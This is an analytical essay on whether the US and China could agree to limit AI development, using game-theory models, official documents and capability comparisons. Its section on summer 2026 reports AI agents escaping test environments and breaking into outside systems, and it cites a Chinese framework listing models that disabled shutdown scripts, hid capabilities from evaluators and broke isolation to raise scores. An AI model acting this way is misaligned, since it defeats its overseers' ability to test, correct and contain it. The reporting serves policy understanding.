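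*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the two countries face a trust dilemma. It starts from the beliefs of those who advocate racing, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If they are right, a rival facing permanent subjection has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people controlling it could overpower every other institution at home. A country would face these dangers even if it advanced alone, so its best outcome is mutual restraint.

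Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for advancing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so they think verification could be good enough even if it were far from perfect. But the payoffs are only illustrative, and if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the government would need to see more than a 50 percent chance that its rival would hold back.

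The argument also relies heavily on the assumption that AGI would give the winner a decisive advantage. A government that agrees with Fearon that AGI would not overcome nuclear deterrence has less to fear from losing the race, but it also has less reason to expect the race to end in war. It would then give more weight to ordinary profits and products when ranking the possible outcomes, and these favour racing.

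In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) begin with the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing, with payoffs of 4 for advancing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They then lower the payoff for advancing alone to 3 because a rival could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres before the lead became decisive. Advancing alone is then no better than mutual restraint, so a side gains nothing by racing if the other holds back.

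They take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to. In every version, including the one that represents the case for racing, mutual restraint is worth 3 and mutual racing at most 2. They never question this ranking, though it matters most for whether there is a zone of limits that would leave both countries better off.

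### A model with thresholds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a catastrophe must be before self-interest favours a pause. In their model, two countries each choose to race to superintelligence or to pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W runs from 0, when the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, when the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control of its system, both countries suffer a harm of size C, which is unrelated to the C used above for mutual restraint.

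In Roussel and colleagues' model, when both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>), where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is uncertainty. Safety, *s*, is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a win by a racing country leads to catastrophe 15 percent of the time. That figure is based on surveys of AI researchers.

A country that races while its rival pauses gets a boost of B = (1 − *s*)/σ, which multiplies its odds of winning by e<sup>B</sup>. If e<sup>B</sup> is 2, even odds become two to one, and its chance of winning rises from 50 to 67 percent. Against a rival that pauses, the leader prefers to pause as well if

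C ≥ (W/(1 − *s*)) × (1 − e<sup>−B</sup>) × P<sub>lose</sub> − 1,

where P<sub>lose</sub> is its chance of losing when both make the same choice. With even odds and e<sup>−B</sup> at 0.5, the threshold is about 0.67 when the winner takes everything and about 0.17 when W is 0.7. In the first case, a leader will match a pause if it thinks a catastrophe would cost at least two-thirds as much as a safe win would gain.

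The results fall into four "worlds". Three of them appear when the two countries are level, the winner takes everything, and e<sup>B</sup> is 2. The table shows the payoffs multiplied by 100 to match the 100-point prize used earlier.

| Cost of catastrophe | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 51.7 | 35 | 28.3 | Preemption: both race |
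| 100 | 50 | 46.7 | 27.5 | 23.3 | Trust: each matches the other |
| 200 | 50 | 36.7 | 12.5 | 13.3 | Safe Harmony: both pause |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a trust dilemma. In the third row, each country would pause even if its rival raced, so the two wouldn't need an agreement.

The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when the race is unequal. Suppose the leader would win 80 percent of the time and a catastrophe means a loss of 100 points. The leader pauses whatever the follower does, because it will probably win anyway and has the most to lose from a catastrophe. The follower races because that is its best chance of overtaking. The leader then expects 61.7 points and the follower 23.3. A mutual pause would give them 80 and 20, so the follower would refuse it unless the leader made up the difference of at least 3.3 points. The leader would gain 18.3 points from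 a mutual pause, so it could do this and still come out ahead. Because only the follower races without an agreement, it can ask for more than a follower that expects both sides to race.

Uncertainty also makes a pause easier in this model. At level odds with W at 1, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the leader's threshold from 1.59 to 0.76. Roussel and colleagues present σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one country always wins, and σ only pulls the odds towards even and shrinks the reward for racing alone. A government that doubted whether anyone could build superintelligence might reason differently.

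### What would have to change to produce deadlock

The appendix to the paper gives each country the same chance of winning when both pause as when both race. A mutual pause therefore leaves the odds as they were and removes the 15 percent risk. Subtracting the payoff for mutual racing from the payoff for a mutual pause gives

(1 − *s*) × (C + 1 − W × P<sub>lose</sub>),

which is positive for any catastrophe that costs anything at all. So the model can't produce deadlock. It assumes that both countries prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing and tests only whether restraint would be stable. That is a fair answer to critics who say that each side would cheat, but it doesn't address a government that would rather race.

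With any of several plausible changes, the example would include such a government. The table shows what that government expects from restraint and from mutual racing, for a mild catastrophe and a severe one. The winner still takes everything, and the two countries are equally likely to win unless the table gives other odds.

| Change | Restraint / racing if catastrophe costs 50 | Restraint / racing if catastrophe costs 200 |
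|---|---|---|
| None | 50 / 35 | 50 / 12.5 |
| The leader would win a race 80 percent of the time, but a pause would let the follower draw level (leader's payoffs) | 50 / 60.5 | 50 / 38 |
| Racing brings each side other benefits worth 20 | 50 / 55 | 50 / 32.5 |
| The limit is a permanent ban, and a world without superintelligence is worth 30 to each side | 30 / 35 | 30 / 12.5 |
| A catastrophe is just as likely after a pause | 35 / 35 | 12.5 / 12.5 |

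Each of the middle three changes leads to deadlock if the catastrophe is mild, but a severe enough catastrophe makes a deal possible again. Under the last change, a pause doesn't make AI any safer, so a greater fear of catastrophe doesn't strengthen the case for pausing, and any downside of pausing makes racing the better choice.

Concessions from the follower could make a pause better than racing for both countries, even if the pause let the follower catch up. In that case, the leader expects 60.5 points from a race and the follower 9.5, for a total of 70, compared with 100 from a pause. A pause that preserved the lead would leave both better off without concessions, with 80 points for the leader and 20 for the follower. In the rows on other benefits and on a permanent ban, the two countries together expect more from racing than from restraint, so no concession from one to the other could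 make restraint better for both.

### Models in which both sides may prefer the race

Deadlock does appear in a model by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026). Their paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studies two companies and suggests that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company chooses how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. A company's profits rise with its own capability and fall by a smaller amount with its rival's, so both earn more when they advance together.

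Both companies do better by racing than by keeping pace with safety research when the growth that pacing gives up exceeds the risk it avoids. This happens when the risk is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full development speed, α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. For example, if each side's gains grow by 4 percent a year when both race and by 2 percent when both pace at half speed, both prefer to race as long as the chance of disaster is constant and below 2 percent a year.

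That adds up to about an 18 percent chance of disaster over ten years, a high risk to accept for two points of growth. The cutoff is so high because a disaster in the model costs a company only its future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that counted wider social losses would pace more readily. Governments presumably count more of those losses, so their deadlock should end at a lower level of risk.

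If two companies start level with each other and with safety research, and each can see what the other is doing and respond at once, they can sustain permanent pacing whenever both prefer it to racing. Each keeps to the slower pace because a breach would set off a permanent race. This makes deadlock more important than the familiar prisoner's dilemma. Delays in detecting a breach can upset this arrangement, so they affect whether an agreement would survive cheating.

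*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published two months earlier by the same two economists, presents a related model in which the danger comes from each new advance, not from existing systems. When the risk is low relative to profits, a company keeps developing AI regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If neither company trusts the other to behave rationally, both race until disaster strikes.

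One of the paper's examples contains all three games. Two companies share a market, and each can raise its profits by improving its product and by taking customers from the other. With one set of figures, a company that advances alone from a level start raises its profits at a rate of 0.8, while two that advance together raise them at only 0.3, because neither takes customers from the other.

- While the risk from further development is below 0.3, both gain by advancing together, which is deadlock.
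- Between 0.3 and 0.8, both would gain by stopping together, but each would gain more by going on alone, which is a prisoner's dilemma.
- Above 0.8, each prefers to stop if the other does, which is a trust dilemma.

In the example, the risk rises with the level of technology, passing 0.3 at a level of about 1.0 and 0.8 at about 3.5. In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh calculate, both companies stop only at 3.5, although both would have done better by stopping at 1.0.

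The dispute over which game the race is may therefore be partly about how dangerous the next step is. Someone who sees little danger in the next generation of models and someone who sees a lot could both be describing the same race correctly at different stages. So two governments that would refuse a pause today might still accept one that took effect only when tests showed a certain level of danger.

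A race can also be a deadlock for only one side, meaning that side prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint while its rival does not. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* values the outcome at zero if nobody builds superintelligence. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a catastrophe −9, building alone is better than mutual restraint only when the chance of catastrophe is below 10 percent. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma below that figure and a trust dilemma above it. If both sides are equally likely to win, neither prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint. But a side with a 70 percent chance of winning prefers mutual racing if the chance of catastrophe is below about 4 percent, while its rival would still rather have both stop. American leaders would be in that position if they were confident of winning and thought the danger small.

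### Why a government might prefer the race

The most common argument for racing compares it with falling behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. They liken this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In a similar example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. A U.S. government that cares only about national survival will then build its own.

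Even if this reasoning is sound, we can't infer anything about the zone from it. In all three games, each side does better when both race than when it alone holds back, so a fear of falling behind is equally consistent with each game. In the example, a deal that reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 percent to 5 percent would make restraint the safer choice. Showing that the game is deadlock requires comparing the race with a deal that both sides keep.

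In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a country with "a healthy lead" could use part of it for safety work at the most dangerous moment, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that this plan assumes China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence. It adds that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. A mutual slowdown that preserved the lead would also give American researchers the same extra time for safety work. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore a good reason for Washington to refuse equal caps on compute, but a poor reason to refuse a freeze that preserved its lead.

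Two other arguments that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out apply even when both sides comply. One is that powerful AI could cure diseases and raise incomes, so delay would hurt everyone. A commenter on the forum post adds that fast progress could decide whether an individual leader dies of old age. The other is that safety researchers learn most from the most capable models, so a pause would delay their work too. If both arguments are right, restraint would sacrifice more benefits and add less safety than its supporters think.

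Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Many safeguards also depend on laws, institutions and agreements, which take time to establish however good the models are. This seems a strong argument for pacing, because researchers would still get new models to study, but more slowly. It is a weaker argument for a long pause, because researchers would have plenty of time but no access to the more capable systems that worry them most.

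Some scholars also think a race is less dangerous to peace than its critics do. Sarah Kreps, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. If she is right, mutual racing is worth more to both governments than it is in most of these models. That would weaken the case for any limit, especially a permanent ban, because a ban would give up all the gains from AGI while pacing would only delay them.

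## How much each government fears losing control of AI

In the race models, a severe enough danger turns deadlock into a game in which both sides want restraint. A modeller can set the danger at any level, but a real negotiation depends on how severe leaders in Washington and Beijing believe it is, and their words and actions give only indirect evidence of that.

### Why a shared danger widens the zone

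In the 100-point example, each side loses 10 points by racing, and the zone runs from 50 to 70. If both governments come to believe that racing adds a 10 percent chance of an AI disaster in which each would lose 100 points, each side's expected loss rises from 10 to 20. The leader then expects 40 points from a race instead of 50, and the follower expects 20 instead of 30, so the zone runs from 40 to 80. It doubles in width because the risk lowers both sides' no-agreement values.

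A limit creates that much room only if it removes all of the added danger. If it removes half, each side still expects to lose 5 points under the deal, and the zone runs from 45 to 75. An incident channel would probably remove much less than half, because it helps only after something has gone wrong.

Fear on one side is enough to widen the zone, but it exposes that side to worse terms. If only the follower expects to lose 20 points by racing, the zone runs from 50 to 80, and all the added terms favour the leader. A frightened government therefore has a reason to hide its fear.

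Fear of losing control can also make a deal possible where none was before. When racing brings each side a net gain of 10 points, the leader demands 70 and the follower concedes only 50. A limit that removes the danger can close that gap if the two sides together expect more than 20 points of harm from racing. If each side would lose 100 points in a disaster, each must put the chance of one at slightly more than 10 percent. If they put the loss at 1,000 points, because survival matters to them far more than winning, slightly more than 1 percent is enough. Two governments can therefore reject the most pessimistic forecasts and still have reason to accept a limit.

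Only some of the dangers from one country's AI extend to the other. Loss of control is one, because a system that escapes its developers can do damage in any country. Misuse is another, because criminals or terrorists can attack either country with a model from the other. According to an article for Tech Policy Press, a cyberattack on much of China's manufacturing would disrupt the world about as much as the COVID pandemic did, which gives Washington a stake in the security of Chinese factories.

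The fear that the other government will use AI to do harm differs from the fear of losing control of it. An AI system that can break into Chinese power stations frightens Beijing but is useful to Washington. Banning it would help China about as much as it hurt the United States, so this fear raises the value of winning the race more than it raises the harm that racing does to both countries.

Fear of misuse is a reason to test models before release and to adopt rules that keep powerful ones from non-state groups. The main reason to accept pacing, a pause or a ban on superintelligence is fear of losing control of AI.

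### Washington's controls on powerful models

The Trump administration's actions show that it fears misuse of AI. In 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos proved so good at hacking that the White House set up what amounts to compulsory pre-approval for frontier models, according to *China's Mythos Moment* in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

The rules are secret, but the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report that favours talks on pacing, describes some of their effects. The administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, taking them off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. These steps cost American companies money, so they are better evidence of fear than a speech.

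But the controls restrict who may use a finished model. A company can still train a stronger one and run it internally. The administration also exempted Chinese models with published weights after American technology companies objected to restrictions on them.

American leaders show much less sign of fearing loss of control. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. His vice-president, JD Vance, said in 2025 that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Bessent has sounded more worried. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) notes his warning that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale, but that is again a fear of misuse.

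### Beijing's frameworks and Xi's speech

Chinese officials have put their fear of losing control of AI in writing, and their wording has become more direct. In September 2024, a framework issued under the guidance of China's cyberspace regulator raised the possibility of future AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with people for control. The 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence to the scenario and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked that principle to threats to human survival, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Sheehan and Singer saw growing concern in the 2025 version about both loss of control and abuse of open-source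 models.

On 17 July 2026, Xi gave a speech in Shanghai to accompany the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body that China leads. In the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for early-warning and emergency systems to keep AI under human control, and for measures to "forestall loss of control". According to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, this was his first known reference to loss of control of AI in particular.

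Most of Xi's speech concerned growth, open-source technology and help for developing countries. He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with both speed and stability. He was asking for better control of AI, but nothing in the speech suggested that China would slow its development.

In May 2026, Chinese regulators also issued guidelines requiring companies that build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Like the American controls, the guidelines let companies keep building more capable models.

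### What the incidents of summer 2026 changed

In July an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also entered outside systems. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. In August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around restrictions in a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, so neither government could treat escapes as a purely foreign problem.

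How far these cases amount to loss of control is debatable. Anthropic found in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that a configuration error had connected its models to the internet during tests that were supposed to be simulations, which can be seen as the testers' mistake. It also found that the models had discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real, which is harder to blame on the configuration error.

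The incidents clearly influenced Chinese policy documents. In 2024, TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, treated loss of control as a future possibility it could not rule out. Its third framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, includes a boxed list of behaviour that the industry has already reported. Some models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, some hid their capabilities from evaluators, and some broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to raise their test scores. TC260 also warned that AI had begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people needed to watch whether its progress would outrun their control.

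The same framework still makes innovation and development the "first priority" of AI governance. Its list of safety risks also includes export controls that cut off chips and software. This is a complaint about American policy, so the framework combines a danger both countries face with one the United States deliberately creates for China.

American policy changed less. Reuters reported that before the September talks, American officials suggested that AI companies in both countries police themselves and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI, and some members of Congress demanded hearings. The incidents may help explain why the September summit produced an incident channel, although the two governments had agreed in May, before the break-ins, to hold talks. The incidents did not make the administration more open to a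 pause, which Bessent ruled out on 8 September.

The breakouts also exposed a gap in American policy. They involved internal models, and a system of approvals for public release does little to stop a model from escaping while its developer is still testing it. To prevent that, the two governments would need rules on how companies train and test models. Such rules would come closer to pacing than anything either government has accepted.

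### What Chinese writers mean by losing control

The Center for American Progress, citing Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, notes that Chinese writers define loss of control in many ways. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) reports that Chinese literature has no established definition. Writers generally treat loss of control as the opposite of control, so its meaning depends on what they think control requires.

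The different meanings of "controllability" in Chinese policy would require very different limits on AI. Arcesati finds that the term can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. To her, an essay in the party's leading theory journal, published the day before Xi's speech, seemed to favour a broader sense, in which people keep their own judgment and power in a world full of AI.

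| What control requires | What would count as losing it | Limit that would help |
|---|---|---|
| People can stop any AI system | A system copies itself and seeks power | Pacing, a pause or a ban |
| Agents stay within their instructions | An agent deletes files or enters another network | Testing and incident alerts |
| The party supervises what AI tells the public | A chatbot spreads banned political content | None; domestic rules would do |
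| China does not depend on foreign suppliers | The United States cuts off chips | None; access to chips or domestic production would help |
| People make the important decisions | Commanders defer to a machine | Human control of weapons |

Arcesati thinks Xi may have the unpredictable behaviour of AI systems in mind when he distinguishes "inherent" from "secondary" risks. But she finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about AI with aims of its own, the main worry of Western safety researchers. Some Chinese institutions take a broad view of the danger. *China-US launch AI dialogue* reports that in May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises.

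Differences in terminology can also hide work that a treaty would need to cover. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes Chinese work on self-improving AI as an effort that is hard to recognize. Drawing on Qian's research, Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that people in the West underestimate this work partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. A limit on "recursive self-improvement" might therefore miss some of the Chinese projects it was meant for unless negotiators defined it by what a system does.

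### What documents and surveys show

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents on AI risk, collected in April 2024, including laws, standards, company white papers and reports on new models. Researchers read each line in the original language and sorted 430 passages by risk and by proposed remedy. Two of them then independently judged whether the two countries' views overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and settled disagreements by discussion.

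| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems; too little information for users | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested groups together |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; systems that are hard to explain or that fail in new conditions | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

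The two countries agreed most on everyday faults that each can fix alone. Their agreement on dangerous capabilities, the category closest to catastrophe, was rated only moderate. The United States discussed chemical and biological weapons more often, and one Chinese testing body listed hazardous chemicals as forbidden content alongside gambling and pornography. Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about AI that copies itself or evades oversight, but American documents discussed such AI far more. The two countries also overlapped only weakly on controls on inputs, which is discouraging for pacing because a ceiling on compute would be such a control.

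That finding describes the two countries as they were in early 2024 and is now out of date. TC260 published its first warning about loss of control five months after the researchers collected their documents. Much of the American evidence came from Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. Loss of control may now come up more in official Chinese texts than in official American ones.

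The sample is also uneven. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese passages but only 22 of the 189 American ones, so the study partly compares Chinese companies with American government agencies. It shows which subjects officials could discuss in similar terms, but offers little evidence of how much either government would give up to avoid a catastrophe.

Surveys come closer to measuring fear. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes small exercises in which he asked influential members of China's AI policy community to rank a list of risks by how much each would worry them over the next decade. The effect on jobs ranked sixth out of seven in early 2024 and second in early 2026. Sheehan likens these exercises to focus groups, so the rankings are only suggestive. Worry about jobs gives Beijing a reason to manage how fast companies adopt AI, but it could do that without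 an agreement with Washington.

Many AI researchers fear losing control of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some of them were asked how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent. That is an estimate of the whole risk, but whether limits would leave both countries better off depends on how much of the risk racing adds.

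The Chinese public appears much more optimistic about AI than the American public. In *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, Qian cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents considered AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans. In 2024, the Pew Research Center found that 56 percent of 1,013 American experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, but only 17 percent of 5,410 American adults did.

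These questions ask people to weigh all of AI's benefits against all its harms, so a respondent could fear a catastrophe and still answer that AI does more good. Chinese answers need extra caution, since Wang (2026) argues that China's AI debate is quiet because of "control, not consent". The American public's worry has little direct effect on the zone while Trump discounts it, though Congress or a later president could give it more weight.

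### The party's own reason for fear

The Chinese Communist Party may fear losing control of AI even if it doesn't share Western ideas about the technology. The Center for American Progress argues that the party wants above all to stay in power, and that a rogue AI could threaten its rule by causing chaos across the country. That would give the party a self-interested reason for restraint. Thorbecke likewise thinks Xi's interest in order leaves a chance to cooperate on reducing risk, though that chance is shrinking.

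China's domestic policy partly fits this argument. Beijing has regulated generative AI since 2023 and has added rules for humanlike AI and agents. But most of these rules cover what AI products do to Chinese users. A party that feared for its survival could enforce them strictly and still push its laboratories to build stronger models, especially since obedient AI helps it monitor the population.

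Falling behind could also weaken the party. *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) describes a pattern in which the party uses technology to drive growth when it feels vulnerable and reasserts control when it feels strong. If the pattern holds, Beijing will become more cautious as its models approach the frontier. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees that happening already. She writes in the DigiChina forum that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while they lagged.

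The pattern complicates a deal. Washington would most easily accept terms that preserve its lead, but those terms would leave the party feeling vulnerable, which is when it has been least willing to restrain technology. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of the Chinese company Huawei, has suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up before they can "feel the risks" that American companies describe.

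In June a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai predicted that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of 2026. If Beijing kept such a model from open release, it would give up some of its influence abroad, so the decision would be better evidence that it fears losing control of AI than another framework would be. But Beijing might instead want to prevent misuse, or to keep Chinese know-how at home, which Arcesati suggests as a possible reason for restrictions on open models.

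### Rhetoric, confidence and fear of the other side's companies

Thorbecke reports that Beijing has dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and seen calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. She adds that TC260 published its latest framework in English, evidently for Western readers. Lu points out that Chinese leaders gain credibility abroad by sharing foreign concerns, and she leaves open whether their new tone is opportunistic.

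Some of Beijing's concern is probably sincere, because officials have repeated it for domestic readers and imposed related requirements on Chinese companies. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, collects Chinese statements in favour of global AI governance going back to 2017. This record makes it less likely that Beijing invented its concern for the 2026 summits. But none of the statements committed China to building less capable models, so they don't show that Beijing would give up much for safety.

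Leaders can also be sincere about the risks of AI and confident that they can manage them. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as a powerful technology that they can govern, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A leader who believes this will write many rules and still rate the danger of racing as low. If Xi trusts regulation and Trump doubts the danger exists, both may put the loss from a race closer to 10 points than to 20, and only outside experts' estimates will produce the wider zone.

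Alternatively, each government may trust its own companies and fear the other's. On 13 September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. The Center for American Progress thinks the Chinese Communist Party probably sees a greater risk of uncontrollable AI from an American company rushing out a model under competitive pressure than from Chinese laboratories, which the party believes it can manage. Bessent expressed a similar view from the American side in his remarks about dangerous Chinese models.

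Such mistrust doesn't by itself narrow the zone for a mutual limit. If each side expects 10 points of harm from the other's laboratories and none from its own, a limit that binds both still spares each side 10 points, so the zone still runs from 40 to 80. But each government would see no danger in secretly continuing alone, because it trusts its own laboratories and the rival's would be idle. That belief makes a trust dilemma more like a prisoner's dilemma, so a deal would need penalties for cheating.

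Mistrust also affects what each side asks for first. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster China Central Television demanded in a post that the United States prove its rules bind American companies before asking China to restrict its own. It also asked both sides to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. The Center for American Progress replies that Washington already restricts American models more than Chinese ones, so it could meet much of the demand without giving up much. Washington could do so more convincingly by publishing its approval rules, because Beijing has no reason to give it credit for restrictions Beijing cannot read.

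## How each side judges the balance of power in AI

Fear of an AI disaster can create a range of deals that both the United States and China prefer to racing. That range disappears under mutual optimism, when both sides rate their own chances of winning so highly that no deal can satisfy both.

In the 100-point example, suppose the leader puts its chance of winning at 0.75 and the follower puts its own at 0.5. Racing still takes 10 points from each side. The leader now expects 65 points from a race, so it demands at least that much in a deal. The follower expects 40, so it would let the leader have at most 60, and no split is acceptable to both.

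| Leader's estimate of its own chance | Follower's estimate of its own chance | Cost of racing to each | Least the leader accepts | Most the follower allows it | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 10 | 50 | 70 | 50 to 70 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 10 | 65 | 60 | Empty |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 15 | 60 | 65 | 60 to 65 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 10 | 40 | 80 | 40 to 80 |

In the second row the two estimates add up to 1.25, so the sides together expect to win 125 points of a 100-point prize. The extra 25 points exceed the 20 that a race would waste, so the zone disappears. If each side loses 15 points by racing, the waste rises to 30 and a narrow zone returns. Pessimism widens the zone. In the last row each side doubts its own chances, and the zone is twice as wide as in the starting case.

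These estimates matter mainly for pacing, a verified pause and a ban on superintelligence, because the two governments can accept incident alerts and human control of nuclear weapons even if they disagree completely about who will win.

Each side's judgement also depends on how it expects the race to end. Washington and Beijing could agree on who is ahead today and still find no limits that both prefer to racing, because each expects the trend to favour it.

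### How large the gap is

Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that China's best models had trailed America's by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It compared them on an index that combines many tests. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models in spring 2026.

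Comparisons of test scores made the race look closer. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best models at 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 9 percent for May and 6 percent for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record.

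In early December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model scored 47, and no Chinese model made the top ten. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) notes that the gap had been only four points in January.

Much of that change comes from Artificial Analysis revising its index in late October to add harder reasoning, real software engineering and more questions that developers can't see in advance. Qi Ruifeng (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur, points out in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that one Kimi model fell sharply from fourth in the world under the new version. Qi thinks the new version is fairer because long, complex tasks now matter more than answering questions.

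But the new test isn't the only reason the gap grew. Under the revised index alone, according to Huxiu, it went from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, because the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. American companies released many models in that period, though, and one strong Chinese model could reverse part of the change.

Even when the gap is measured in months, its size depends on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that developers release models in steps, so a follower's model rarely matches a leader's exactly. Suppose a Chinese model scores 50 in July, and American models scored 48 in January and 54 in April. China is six months behind if compared with the January model and three months behind if compared with the April model. A straight line between the two American models reaches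 50 in February, which makes the gap five months. The analyst prefers this last kind of estimate, which fits a smooth trend.

The gap also differs by skill. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI cautions that its estimate of Kimi's overall hacking ability comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Mutual optimism can arise even if neither side is careless, because a Chinese official can cite genuine results in front-end coding and an American official can cite genuine results in hacking.

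### What produces the gap

Compute is the clearest American advantage. Huxiu reports an estimate that a leading American laboratory, apparently OpenAI, has the computing power of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times DeepSeek's. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in known AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. The data covered only a minority of the world's total, and China has reasons to hide its machines.

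*Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so a 36-fold advantage in chips would make research only six times as fast.

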